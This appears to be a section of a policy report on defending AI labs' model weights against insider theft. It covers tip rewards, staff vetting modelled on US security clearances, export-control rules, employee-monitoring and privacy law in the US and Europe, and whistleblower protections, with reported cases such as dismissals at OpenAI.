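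Immigration benefits could matter a great deal at an AI lab. An engineer whose right to stay in the United States depends on a job there risks losing both by confessing, and a secure visa would protect the right to stay. Chinese citizens may also fear what will happen to relatives at home, and a visa for one person would not remove that fear. The proposal would help little against two employees who steal files to start their own company, because it targets theft on behalf of foreign states.

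The same benefits could tempt someone to accuse an innocent colleague. Suppose a reward scheme at a lab of 4,000 people produces tips about 80 percent of thieves and 0.5 percent of innocent staff. If the lab has two thieves, the scheme would produce an average of 1.6 correct accusations and 20 false ones, so only about 7 percent of the accused would be guilty. Paying only after a conviction would discourage false accusations, but some honest reports would go unrewarded because they never lead to a conviction.

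A false accusation can do lasting harm. The *Common Sense Guide* warns that people who heard an allegation will remember it even after an inquiry clears the accused. Unless a theft seems imminent, investigators should therefore look for evidence that does not come from the accuser before they question the accused or restrict their access. They should do the same when a confessed thief names accomplices in return for leniency, since the thief may get a better deal by naming more people.

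### Do conspiracies expose themselves?

A lab might hope that a ring will give itself away without any of this. The physicist David Grimes offered a mathematical version of the idea. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how long large supposed conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. He assumed that each participant has a small chance, p, of revealing the secret in any year, by accident or on purpose. With N participants, the chance that at least one does so in a year is

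Φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the number of participants stays the same, the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−Φt)

Grimes estimated that each conspirator has about a four-in-a-million chance of exposing the plot in a given year, so the risk of exposure is substantial only for huge groups. Grist's *Most conspiracy theories have one giant problem* reported his result for an imagined climate-change hoax, which should come out within 3.7 years if every scientific body that endorses the consensus took part, or 26.77 years if only active researchers did. For three thieves, the chance of exposure would be about 0.000012 per year, or 0.012 percent over ten years, and would take more than 50,000 years to reach one half.

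Critics had good reasons to doubt Grimes's estimate. Grimes based it on three conspiracies that had already come to light, as The Correspondent's *How long does it take for a conspiracy to come out?* explained, so it is weak evidence about those that stayed hidden. The philosophy paper *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* makes the same point about conspiracies in general and calls Grimes's study "seriously flawed". A critic in Little Atoms asked why someone's chance of leaking should stay constant when some secrets matter less as years pass. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), a reader called the values in the model "completely unsupportable".

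Statisticians also found an error in the equations for groups that change in size. Grimes published a correction in March 2016 and said his conclusions stood because they were based on a constant number of conspirators. The error doesn't affect the formula above, but the formula still needs a believable value of p.

Nobody has measured p for insiders at a technology company. It is probably far higher than four in a million, because thieves have to contact buyers, spend money and use monitored systems. The table applies Grimes's formula to a ring of three for different values of p.

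| Chance per year that each member exposes the ring | Exposed within one year | Exposed within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | 0.001% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 3% | 14% |
| 5% | 13% | 51% |
| 10% | 24% | 74% |

Even at 10 percent, three out of four such rings would still be undetected after a year. The formula also assumes that each member's risk is independent, although one person's mistake may make the others more careful or frighten them into confessing. For a theft of weights, the first few days matter most, because exposure a year later may lead to arrests but cannot recover copies that others have already made.

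## Can an AI lab vet its staff as a government does?

Vetting is meant to keep likely thieves away from the model weights before anyone comes under suspicion. Governments have long vetted people who handle classified information, and a lab can copy much of their procedure. But it lacks a government's records and legal powers, and employment law restricts how it can check people and what it can do with the results.

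### How a US security clearance works

People can't apply for a US security clearance on their own. A government agency, or a contractor already approved to hold secrets, must sponsor them for a job that requires classified information. With few exceptions, only US citizens are eligible.

The applicant fills in a form, the SF-86, which is more than 100 pages long. It asks about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests, and many of the questions cover about the last ten years. Lying on it is a federal crime. Investigators check the answers against police, credit and government records. For a top-secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

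An official called an adjudicator then makes the decision under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which has applied across the US government since 2017. Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, preference for another country, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and computer use.

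Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. Gambling debts count against an applicant, for instance, while debts from a medical emergency matter less if the applicant is paying them off. The adjudicator considers the whole person, and any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. An applicant who is refused gets written reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and can appeal.

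The government used to repeat the investigation every five or ten years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which software regularly checks criminal, financial, travel and other records and alerts an analyst to anything new. The Defense Department had enrolled all its cleared staff by late 2021. These checks can pick up an arrest or a sudden debt within days, but records seldom show a friendship or a grievance.

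### Why a lab cannot simply request clearances

According to FISWG's *Standard Practice Procedures*, a template for defence contractors, a company gets access to classified information by signing a security agreement with the government. It can then request clearances for employees who need them for classified work, but federal rules forbid it from building up a reserve of cleared staff for other purposes.

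The weights of a commercial model are not classified, so training the model does not justify giving an engineer a security clearance. A lab with a classified contract can get some employees cleared for that contract, and may then give them the most sensitive jobs elsewhere in the company. This would not help the lab vet most of its researchers, especially those who are not US citizens.

Governments can vet people for unclassified private jobs if the law provides for it. Anyone who works unescorted in the protected areas of a US nuclear power plant, even a privately run one, has to pass a background investigation, a psychological assessment and an FBI criminal-records check. A similar law for AI labs would give the labs access to some government records without classifying the model weights.

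In Britain, too, a person needs a sponsor to get vetted. Foreign nationals are more likely to qualify there than in the United States, but they usually need several years of residence so that investigators have records to check. Britain also assesses how employers look after cleared staff. A UK government guide for industry (2021) described a scheme that companies without a clearance for their premises could join if they had at least 20 vetted people, or could show that they would within three years.

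### Does clearance prevent espionage?

John Walker, Jerry Whitworth, Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen all held US security clearances while they spied. Ames passed two polygraphs, in 1986 and 1991, after he began selling secrets. These cases show that vetting can fail, but we can't infer from them how often it succeeds, because applicants whom investigators rejected never had the chance to spy.

The low number of known spies could mean that vetting works, or that very few people would betray their country anyway. To tell the difference, an agency would have to give secrets to people who had failed vetting and count how many sold them.

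A clearer weakness is that a check at recruitment can find only signs that already exist. Walker had been in the Navy for about 12 years when he walked into the Soviet embassy.

Many of those signs are also common among honest people. Suppose 30 percent of thieves and 10 percent of honest employees have serious debts. If a lab with 4,000 staff, two of them thieves, refused to employ anyone with such debts, it would lose on average 0.6 thieves and about 400 honest people. Adjudicators therefore look at the circumstances of a debt instead of treating it as an automatic bar.

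Vetting may also reduce the risk of theft by a pair less than its effect on individuals suggests. In the example of Anna and the colleague she might recruit, the risk of a joint theft was one in 10,000. Vetting that halves the number of would-be thieves reduces this to one in 20,000. The risk would fall to one in 40,000 only if vetting also halved the chance that the colleague agrees, and a background check can reveal little about how someone will respond to a friend.

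### What a lab can check itself

A lab's first task is to confirm that applicants are who they claim to be. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told US regulators in a filing before its stock-market listing that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. Anthropic also warned in the filing that states and competitors could pressure employees after they join, which an identity check cannot prevent.

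The SL5 Standard, the draft plan for protecting weights against the most capable states, includes a private version of the clearance system. It assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels based on its access to protected models and critical systems, from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government form, and the lab checks it against sources that a private company may lawfully use.

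| Level | Vetting | Obligations added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and background checks | Sign a standard non-disclosure agreement and acknowledge monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and their references | Acknowledge the two-person rule and give notice of travel |
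| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with the most frequent rescreening | Follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens anyone who moves to a more sensitive job or whose monitoring raises a concern. Thiergart and colleagues leave the detailed definitions and the rules for judging the results to a separate framework document.

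Some of these obligations are directly relevant to known cases. Linwei Ding, for example, hid his roles at two Chinese companies from Google. A rule on second jobs would not have stopped him from hiding them, but it could have given Google a reason to dismiss him as soon as it learned of either company, without first having to prove a theft.

Restricting employees after they leave is harder. California, where many of the leading labs are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar former employees from joining a competitor. A lab there can still hold former employees to their duty of confidentiality.

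Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and say that labs may need government help to defend against the most capable states. A lab cannot check applicants against intelligence files. An applicant who lies on a lab's form usually just loses the job, while lying on the government's form can lead to prison.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later description of the plan, offers two routes. The first is a partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides whom to approve. This would provide the strongest assurance but might need a new law. The second is the five-level system, which labs could run alone. The task force's *Open Questions* leaves unresolved how to apply an equivalent standard to people who are not US citizens or who work in offices abroad. An applicant who has spent most of their life in another country may have few records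 that an American investigator can verify.

Vetting files also give thieves a new target. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had breached its personnel office and stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Someone trying to recruit insiders could use a lab's files to learn which custodians are in debt and which have relatives abroad, so the lab needs to guard the files closely and delete what it no longer needs.

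### California's law on investigative reports

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer pays an outside firm to look into someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get their written permission, and let them request a copy of the report. The act also bars these firms from reporting most criminal convictions more than seven years old.

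Lyons told the Senate that the right to a copy in effect prevents companies from checking for foreign influence. If a report describes an applicant's suspected links to an intelligence service, giving the applicant a copy reveals what the investigators know and perhaps how they learned it. He wants Congress to override the act and give technology companies federal authority to run these checks on employees.

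The complaint has merit, but the act does not ban the checks. It also makes an exception for reports that an employer orders because it suspects an employee of wrongdoing, so the difficulty mainly affects routine checks on people who are not under suspicion. The right to a copy matters most for these people, because an honest applicant whom a report has confused with someone else can correct the mistake only by seeing the report.

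A lab could do more of the vetting itself, since most of the act concerns outside firms. Californian law would still generally entitle people to copies of the public records that an employer collects about them.

### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

Overriding California's law would not remove the problem, because federal law has a similar rule. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a background report has to tell the person in a separate document and get written permission. Before it rejects someone because of the report, it has to give them a copy and a summary of their rights. An outside firm's counterintelligence assessment of an applicant would probably count as such a report.

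Congress has already made an exception for national security investigations, but only government agencies can use it. Lyons's proposal would therefore need to change the federal act as well, or at least state clearly that the new authority takes precedence.

The act has looser rules for investigations of suspected misconduct. An outside firm can investigate an employee without advance notice. If the employer then punishes the employee, it has to provide only a summary of the findings and doesn't have to name the sources. So a lab can keep an investigation of a suspected theft secret more easily than a routine check on a new recruit.

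### The polygraph act

Several US intelligence agencies use polygraphs, which record signs such as pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from requiring or requesting a test for hiring or routine screening. The act does not apply to government employers, and some agencies can also test their contractors' staff.

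An exception allows a private employer to request a polygraph test during an investigation into a specific loss, including industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the missing property, and the employer must have reasonable grounds for suspicion and explain them in writing. Without other evidence, the employer cannot dismiss the employee for the result or for refusing the test.

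Labs probably lose little from the ban on polygraph screening. In 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. Even if the test were more accurate than the committee thought likely in practice, about 1,600 innocent people would fail it at a threshold strict enough to catch eight of the spies.

### Discrimination by origin and citizenship

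Two federal laws limit how a lab can consider nationality when vetting staff. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin, meaning the country a person or their ancestors came from. It protects everyone who works in the United States, whatever their visa. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids many employers from discriminating by citizenship status, but only against some groups, including citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents. This protection does not cover engineers on temporary work visas.

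Both laws have exceptions for security. An employer may reject someone who does not meet a requirement of a government security programme, or limit a job to citizens if a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A lab's own sensitivity levels do not trigger either exception. A lab that decided on its own to keep all engineers of Chinese origin away from the weights would probably break the law.

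Companies have got into legal trouble by vetting staff too cautiously. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department concluded that its export-control checks had placed unnecessary demands on some permanent residents. A lab reduces this risk by asking everyone with the same access the same questions. For example, it can ask all custodians of the weights, including those born in the United States, about foreign income.

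### Deemed exports and technology control plans

Export law, by contrast, sometimes requires a lab to consider nationality. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in the American law and security policy journal Just Security, notes that weapons makers, chip companies and universities have worked under this rule for decades.

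Organizations that handle export-controlled technology use a technology control plan, which specifies who may access which technology. The US Commerce Department looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Most employees never need the controlled material, so the plan can restrict only a few jobs.

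AI labs face an extra difficulty because a model can generate controlled information that was not already in any file. An engineer testing whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon may receive such information in the output. Other industries log who opens which stored file, but Just Security recommends that AI labs instead log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

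If a job involves controlled technology, the lab may have to apply for a licence for each foreign employee. The application includes the employee's CV, which officials check for signs that the employee might pass the technology on. The employee can't do the controlled work until the licence arrives. Nationals of some partner countries can use exceptions, but Chinese nationals have no comparable one. For military technology, which has separate rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that labs may have to exclude them from some weapons-related tests, but not from models in general.

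The rule is a poor substitute for vetting. It does not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so it would not have limited the access of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen with permanent residence, to anything at OpenAI. It also does not restrict US citizens.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. It also had to keep its own foreign employees from using them.

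The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that under such an order, a deemed export could occur even if a foreign employee used a restricted model only indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent that sent requests to it. A company would therefore have to know which of its systems depend on the model and who can use each of them.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. The department withdrew it on 30 June, after 18 days. The withdrawal applied only to those two models, and Anthropic later warned investors that similar restrictions could return, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

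### The government's offer of help

A week before the letter, however, President Trump had signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with AI companies that wanted help protecting their technology. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting".

Government help could avoid some of the limits on private vetting. Just Security suggests that officials keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about someone's access. The lab would then have no secret report to show the applicant. But an engineer who lost a job this way might never learn why, whereas people who fail a clearance investigation can appeal. A fair scheme would need a review process, perhaps run by an official who could see the evidence.

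The 120 days ended in early October 2026. Public reporting does not show whether any lab has received help with vetting. Agencies could comply with the memorandum without offering any, because it permits several kinds of help, including vetting, sharing intelligence and testing security. The memorandum also makes everything subject to available funds and gives companies no right to assistance.

### Should labs exclude people by nationality?

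US senators have asked AI companies how many Chinese nationals have access to their technology. Some Trump administration officials consider employing Chinese nationals a security weakness, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had also discussed barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June.

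The best argument for exclusion is mainly that a government can coerce its citizens. Lyons told the Senate that a 2017 law lets China imprison citizens who refuse to cooperate with their government, which can also put pressure on their families or stop them from leaving the country. An engineer with a spotless record could receive a demand to cooperate years after joining a lab. Lyons added that Chinese recruitment programmes offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more.

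He describes Chinese nationals as often the first victims of this system and calls America's ability to attract foreign talent one of its most decisive advantages. He does not conclude that labs should turn Chinese researchers away. One of his proposals would make it a crime for anyone, of any nationality, to knowingly take money from organisations the government has designated as fronts for economic espionage. His example is Charles Lieber, an American chemist who, he said, drew $50,000 a month from a Chinese university while working at a US laboratory.

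Excluding foreign nationals would affect a large share of the people who build the leading models. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to Just Security. Just Security also cites a finding that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. These figures partly reflect where people studied, so they overstate how many are foreign nationals today. Still, researchers whom American labs reject could take their skills to a competitor, and China is recruiting them.

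A rough calculation shows how blunt exclusion would be even if nationality did predict theft. Suppose a lab has 4,000 staff, including 1,000 foreign nationals and two thieves, and a foreign national is four times as likely to steal as a citizen. The average number of thieves among the foreign nationals is then

2 × (4 × 1,000) / (4 × 1,000 + 1 × 3,000) ≈ 1.1

Excluding all 1,000 non-citizens would remove about 1.1 thieves and 999 honest people, and would leave 0.9 thieves among the citizens. These figures are invented, but the assumed fourfold difference in theft rates errs in favor of exclusion.

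Just Security proposes judging people by their contacts and conduct instead. It cites a US rule on military technology, written for foreign companies whose staff include citizens of other countries. Under that rule, nationality alone does not bar anyone. The company looks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their officials or citizens, or business and financial ties. Just Security recommends a similar review for employees who work with unreleased models, and a fuller one, based on SEAD 4, for the few who can move weights or disable a model's safeguards.

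This approach fits the Alfozan case better than a rule about nationality does. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reported that he had regular contact with a Saudi royal. Such contact is legal and proves nothing about the recording charge, but a lab that knew of it might have asked questions before giving him more access.

Reporting foreign contacts also has weaknesses. Someone who intends to steal can leave a contact off the form. And almost every Chinese engineer stays in touch with Chinese citizens, if only their parents, so a careless reviewer could in effect exclude people by nationality. To avoid this, reviewers have to ask what a relative does for a living and whether the employee depends on anyone abroad for money. Just Security bases its argument on long practice in other industries and gives no figures on how well contacts predict theft.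 The argument for judging individuals therefore rests more on fairness and keeping talent than on proven accuracy.

### What vetting can reveal about ties between employees

Vetting usually examines one person at a time, but the answers people give can also show how employees know each other. Two custodians may have given the same address, named each other as references, worked for the same small company or invested in the same business. The lab has to compare files to find such links, and a reviewer who sees only one applicant's file cannot do that.

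In some known cases, vetting could have found a connection between the employees involved. Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, who are sisters, both worked at Google. At Twitter, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah dealt with the same Saudi official, so honest reports of their foreign contacts would both have named that official. But thieves have good reason to leave out such contacts, and family ties at work are usually innocent.

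A lab can act on a personal relationship between employees without suspecting either of them. If two of its 20 custodians are married or once shared a house, the system that selects approvers can be set never to choose one to approve the other's request. This doesn't affect their pay or reputation, and it prevents a thief from getting approval from the person who would be easiest to recruit. The approval system needs to store only the names of people who should not be paired, not the reason.

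Other ties give screeners nothing to compare. Two employees may become friends after their last screening, or discover a shared grievance over lunch. A sponsor may also keep its sources from learning about each other, as Soviet intelligence did with Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall.

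## What monitoring do privacy and employment laws allow?

To detect insider theft, a lab would want to record activity on work devices, who opens which files, what employees write to each other, which rooms they enter and whom they talk to. Most places where labs operate allow them to record device activity and file access if employees know about it. The rules become stricter as monitoring extends from the lab's own property to employees' private lives.

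| Record | United States | European Union and United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Work devices and file access | Generally lawful, though some states, such as New York, require written notice | Lawful if staff know about it and it is necessary and proportionate |
| Messages on work systems | Generally lawful with notice or consent | Reading the content needs a stronger reason than logging the sender and time |
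| Personal phones and accounts | Off limits without the employee's permission, and California restricts what an employer may ask for | Very hard to justify |
| Badges and cameras | Generally lawful outside private areas such as changing rooms, with extra rules for sound and face scans | Lawful for security, but face recognition is hard to justify |
| Maps of who talks to whom | No general ban, but unlawful as a way of spying on employees who organise | Hard to justify without a specific suspicion |

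### The United States

The main federal law is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part of it, the Wiretap Act, makes it a crime to intercept a conversation or message without the consent of at least one participant. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of secret recording, and a lab that hid a recorder in a break room to catch a thief could commit the same offence. Employers usually ask staff to consent to monitoring when they join. In California, everyone in a confidential conversation must consent before anyone records it, and an employee cannot consent for an outsider on a call.

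The Stored Communications Act covers messages that have already arrived. A company that runs its own email or chat service may read the messages on it, but it may not break into an employee's private account. In 2008 a federal court in New York ruled against a fitness company, Pure Power Boot Camp, whose owner had read a former employee's private email using a password the employee had left saved on a work computer.

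Employees in California have had full rights under the state's Consumer Privacy Act since 2023. A large employer must tell them what data it collects, why, and how long it keeps it. They can ask for a copy of their data or for its deletion, with exceptions for security. The employer may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose.

New regulations under the act took effect in January 2026. A company must now write a risk assessment if it uses software to infer an employee's reliability or behaviour from systematic observation, which is roughly what behaviour analytics does. From 1 January 2027, a company that lets software make a significant decision about someone, such as dismissal, must also give notice first, explain the decision on request and, in many cases, offer a way to opt out. These extra duties apply only if the software replaces human judgement or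 nearly does. They would not apply if an analyst investigates each alert and has the authority to reject it, but they could apply if the analyst approves whatever the software recommends.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to publish a retention policy and get written permission before it collects fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of a face, hand or iris. Employees can sue for $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one, without proving any harm. The act would cover a fingerprint reader on a door or software that recognises faces in camera footage, but not an ordinary badge or plain video. The SL5 Task Force says it is an open question whether the monitoring it wants is feasible in states with laws like this one.

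The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees, with or without a union, the right to act together over pay and working conditions, but it excludes supervisors. An employer breaks the law if it spies on this activity or gives staff the impression that it does. In 2022 the general counsel of the board that enforces the act proposed that intrusive electronic monitoring be presumed illegal if it would discourage a reasonable employee from organising. The acting general counsel withdrew the proposal in February 2025, but the older ban on spying remains.

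### Europe and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. Employees' consent is seldom valid, because they can't easily refuse their employer. Most employers rely on a "legitimate interest", and must show that the monitoring is necessary for that interest, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that the interest outweighs the effect on staff. Before starting systematic monitoring, they usually have to record this reasoning in a data protection impact assessment.

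A lab could make a strong case for logging every read of its weight files but would struggle to justify recording every keystroke in the office. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court refused to let an employer use keystroke records to support a dismissal, because the employer had no specific suspicion when it installed the keylogger.

The leading judgment on monitoring employees' messages comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which covers the United Kingdom as well as the EU. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded the account for about a week, found messages to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for private use of its equipment. In 2017 the court's Grand Chamber ruled 11–6 that Romania had failed to protect his privacy. The Romanian courts had not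 checked whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages.

Since *Bărbulescu*, national courts have had to consider whether the employer gave notice, how much it monitored, what reason it had, whether a less intrusive method was available, what consequences the monitoring had for the employee, and what safeguards applied. The judges in that case also distinguished between recording the flow of messages and reading their content.

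A second case is more favourable to employers who suspect collusion. A Spanish supermarket had lost stock for several months when its manager hid cameras above the tills. After ten days of filming, the company dismissed 14 employees. In 2019, in *López Ribalda*, the Grand Chamber ruled by 14 votes to three that this had not violated the employees' privacy. The judges thought that a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct could justify filming without notice, especially when the employer suspected "concerted action by several employees". A lab with real evidence of collusion could use this argument to justify secret monitoring that is brief and targeted, but not permanent secret monitoring of everyone.

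In Germany, a works council elected by employees has to agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. French employers have to inform and consult a similar body. A lab therefore cannot keep the existence of its detection system secret from European staff, although it can withhold the thresholds.

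The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, which probably includes a detector that scores individual employees. From 2 December 2027, employers that use such a system will have to assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs and tell workers about it in advance. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A lab could not, for example, use AI to scan camera footage for employees who look nervous.

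The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main rules after it left the EU. In guidance published in October 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, told employers to choose the least intrusive monitoring method that works and to reserve covert monitoring for exceptional cases, such as suspected crime, with approval from senior management. In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 staff, because cards would have been enough. A lab would have a better argument for fingerprint readers on the door of a weight enclave, since an employee can lend a card to a colleague, as Linwei Ding allegedly did at Google.

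### Why a map of contacts is harder to justify

A log of weight access includes only people who have used the weights, which the lab has good reason to protect, whereas association analysis can include people just because of whom they know. Under RAND's benchmark, at most 170 people would have direct access to the weights. A contact map of a lab with 4,000 staff would cover all of them and almost eight million pairs of employees, plus any relatives, doctors or lawyers who wrote to them at work.

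The map can also reveal things that employees have not disclosed, such as their religion or union activity. Several employees who enter the same room every Friday at noon may be a prayer group. New links between departments, followed by messages to an outside organiser, may be the start of a union. Either group could look like a group of thieves on the map, because its members come from different teams and share no project.

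The GDPR gives extra protection to data about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation and union membership. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to information from which someone could infer such facts. The case concerned publishing the name of an official's partner, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. A lab that maps its employees' friendships could therefore collect protected data without intending to. The penalties can be large. In 2020 Hamburg's regulator fined the clothing company H&M about €35 million after managers in Nuremberg kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs.

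The poor accuracy of these searches further weakens the legal case for them. Monitoring is legally necessary only if it is likely to work, and when researchers tested algorithms on small rings of conference reviewers, the algorithms missed most of the rings. A lab could more easily justify a search of one suspect's contacts, because it could point to evidence and limit whom the search covers.

### Ways to collect less

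A lab can reduce the intrusion by hiding names. The software gives each employee a code, and the analyst sees only the code, a job category and the unusual activity. In the earlier example of a lab with two thieves and 40 false alarms, if the analyst could use work orders to explain 30 of the false alarms before anybody looked up a name, the lab would identify 12 people instead of 42. But the analyst loses useful context, such as knowing that someone has just changed teams, and can still guess who "the night-shift engineer in Zurich" is. Under the GDPR, coded records count as personal data as long as the lab can link them to names.

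The lab can also require two people, perhaps a security analyst and a privacy lawyer, to agree before the system reveals a name. This prevents an analyst from looking up a friend or a rival, and makes it harder for a spy on the security team to check whether the lab suspects them. However, the lab will identify fewer thieves. If each reviewer independently approves 90 percent of justified requests, both will approve only 81 percent. If the detector flags 90 percent of thieves, the lab would then learn the names of about 73 percent.

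Requiring two reviewers also slows the response. A terabyte can leave over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes, probably long before the reviewers can meet. The lab can solve this by letting the system block a suspicious transfer immediately while keeping the employee's name hidden, since stopping a transfer does not require knowing who started it.

Deleting records early protects employees from misuse of old data, but it can destroy the evidence of a slow theft. Google discovered Ding's uploads seven months after the last one, so a six-month retention limit would have erased every record of them. Setting a different retention period for each kind of record makes more sense, for example several years for reads of the model weights and a few weeks for badge movements and message traffic.

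The least intrusive option is to log all access to the model weights and do little monitoring elsewhere in the office. Totalling access to each checkpoint across accounts can still reveal a theft split among several of them, without recording employees' friendships. This approach would miss a stolen idea, a hidden microphone in an unmonitored room and most signs that someone is recruiting an accomplice.

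A lab could then look at an employee's contacts only once it had other evidence against that employee. Suppose two accomplices each have a 50 percent chance of being caught through ordinary logs, independently of each other. Investigators would catch at least one of them 75 percent of the time, and could then search that person's contacts. The lab would need the general map only in the other 25 percent of cases, and the map would help only if it exposed the pair. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the restriction would weaken detection less than a lab might fear.

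### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee who collects documents to report a danger can look just like a thief. Suppose a lab has two thieves and ten employees who are gathering evidence of a safety problem. If its detector flags 90 percent of each group, it will flag nine would-be whistleblowers and about two thieves.

California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most powerful AI models, protects some of these employees. It forbids a developer to retaliate against a covered employee who reports a concern to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate (FindLaw, 2026). The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law's safety rules or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", which is a risk of killing or seriously injuring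 more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The list of recipients does not include journalists or outside researchers.

If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. To keep the channel anonymous, a lab has to exclude it from monitoring, or an analyst could see who opened the reporting page.

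It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the term could include anyone who works on information security, because the law counts some thefts of weights as critical safety incidents. Members of an insider programme might therefore be protected themselves. Contractors are not protected, though labs often use them to test models for dangers. The institute considers the state's fine for retaliation, at most $10,000 per violation, far too small to deter a large developer, although an employee can also sue for damages.

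Federal law offers little protection specific to AI whistleblowers. Since 2016 it has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that this leaves a gap, because many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal. They favour Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly the same protections.

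Grassley's bill would also protect whistleblowers who report security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). An engineer who told the government that too many colleagues could copy the weights would probably be protected. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November.

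### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after a leak investigation. The news site The Information had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security team then called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

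Balesni said the investigators suspected that the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on the encrypted app Signal. Some of the three had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three to meetings at the same hour and fired them.

OpenAI said on 1 October that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. It later denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the information was. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

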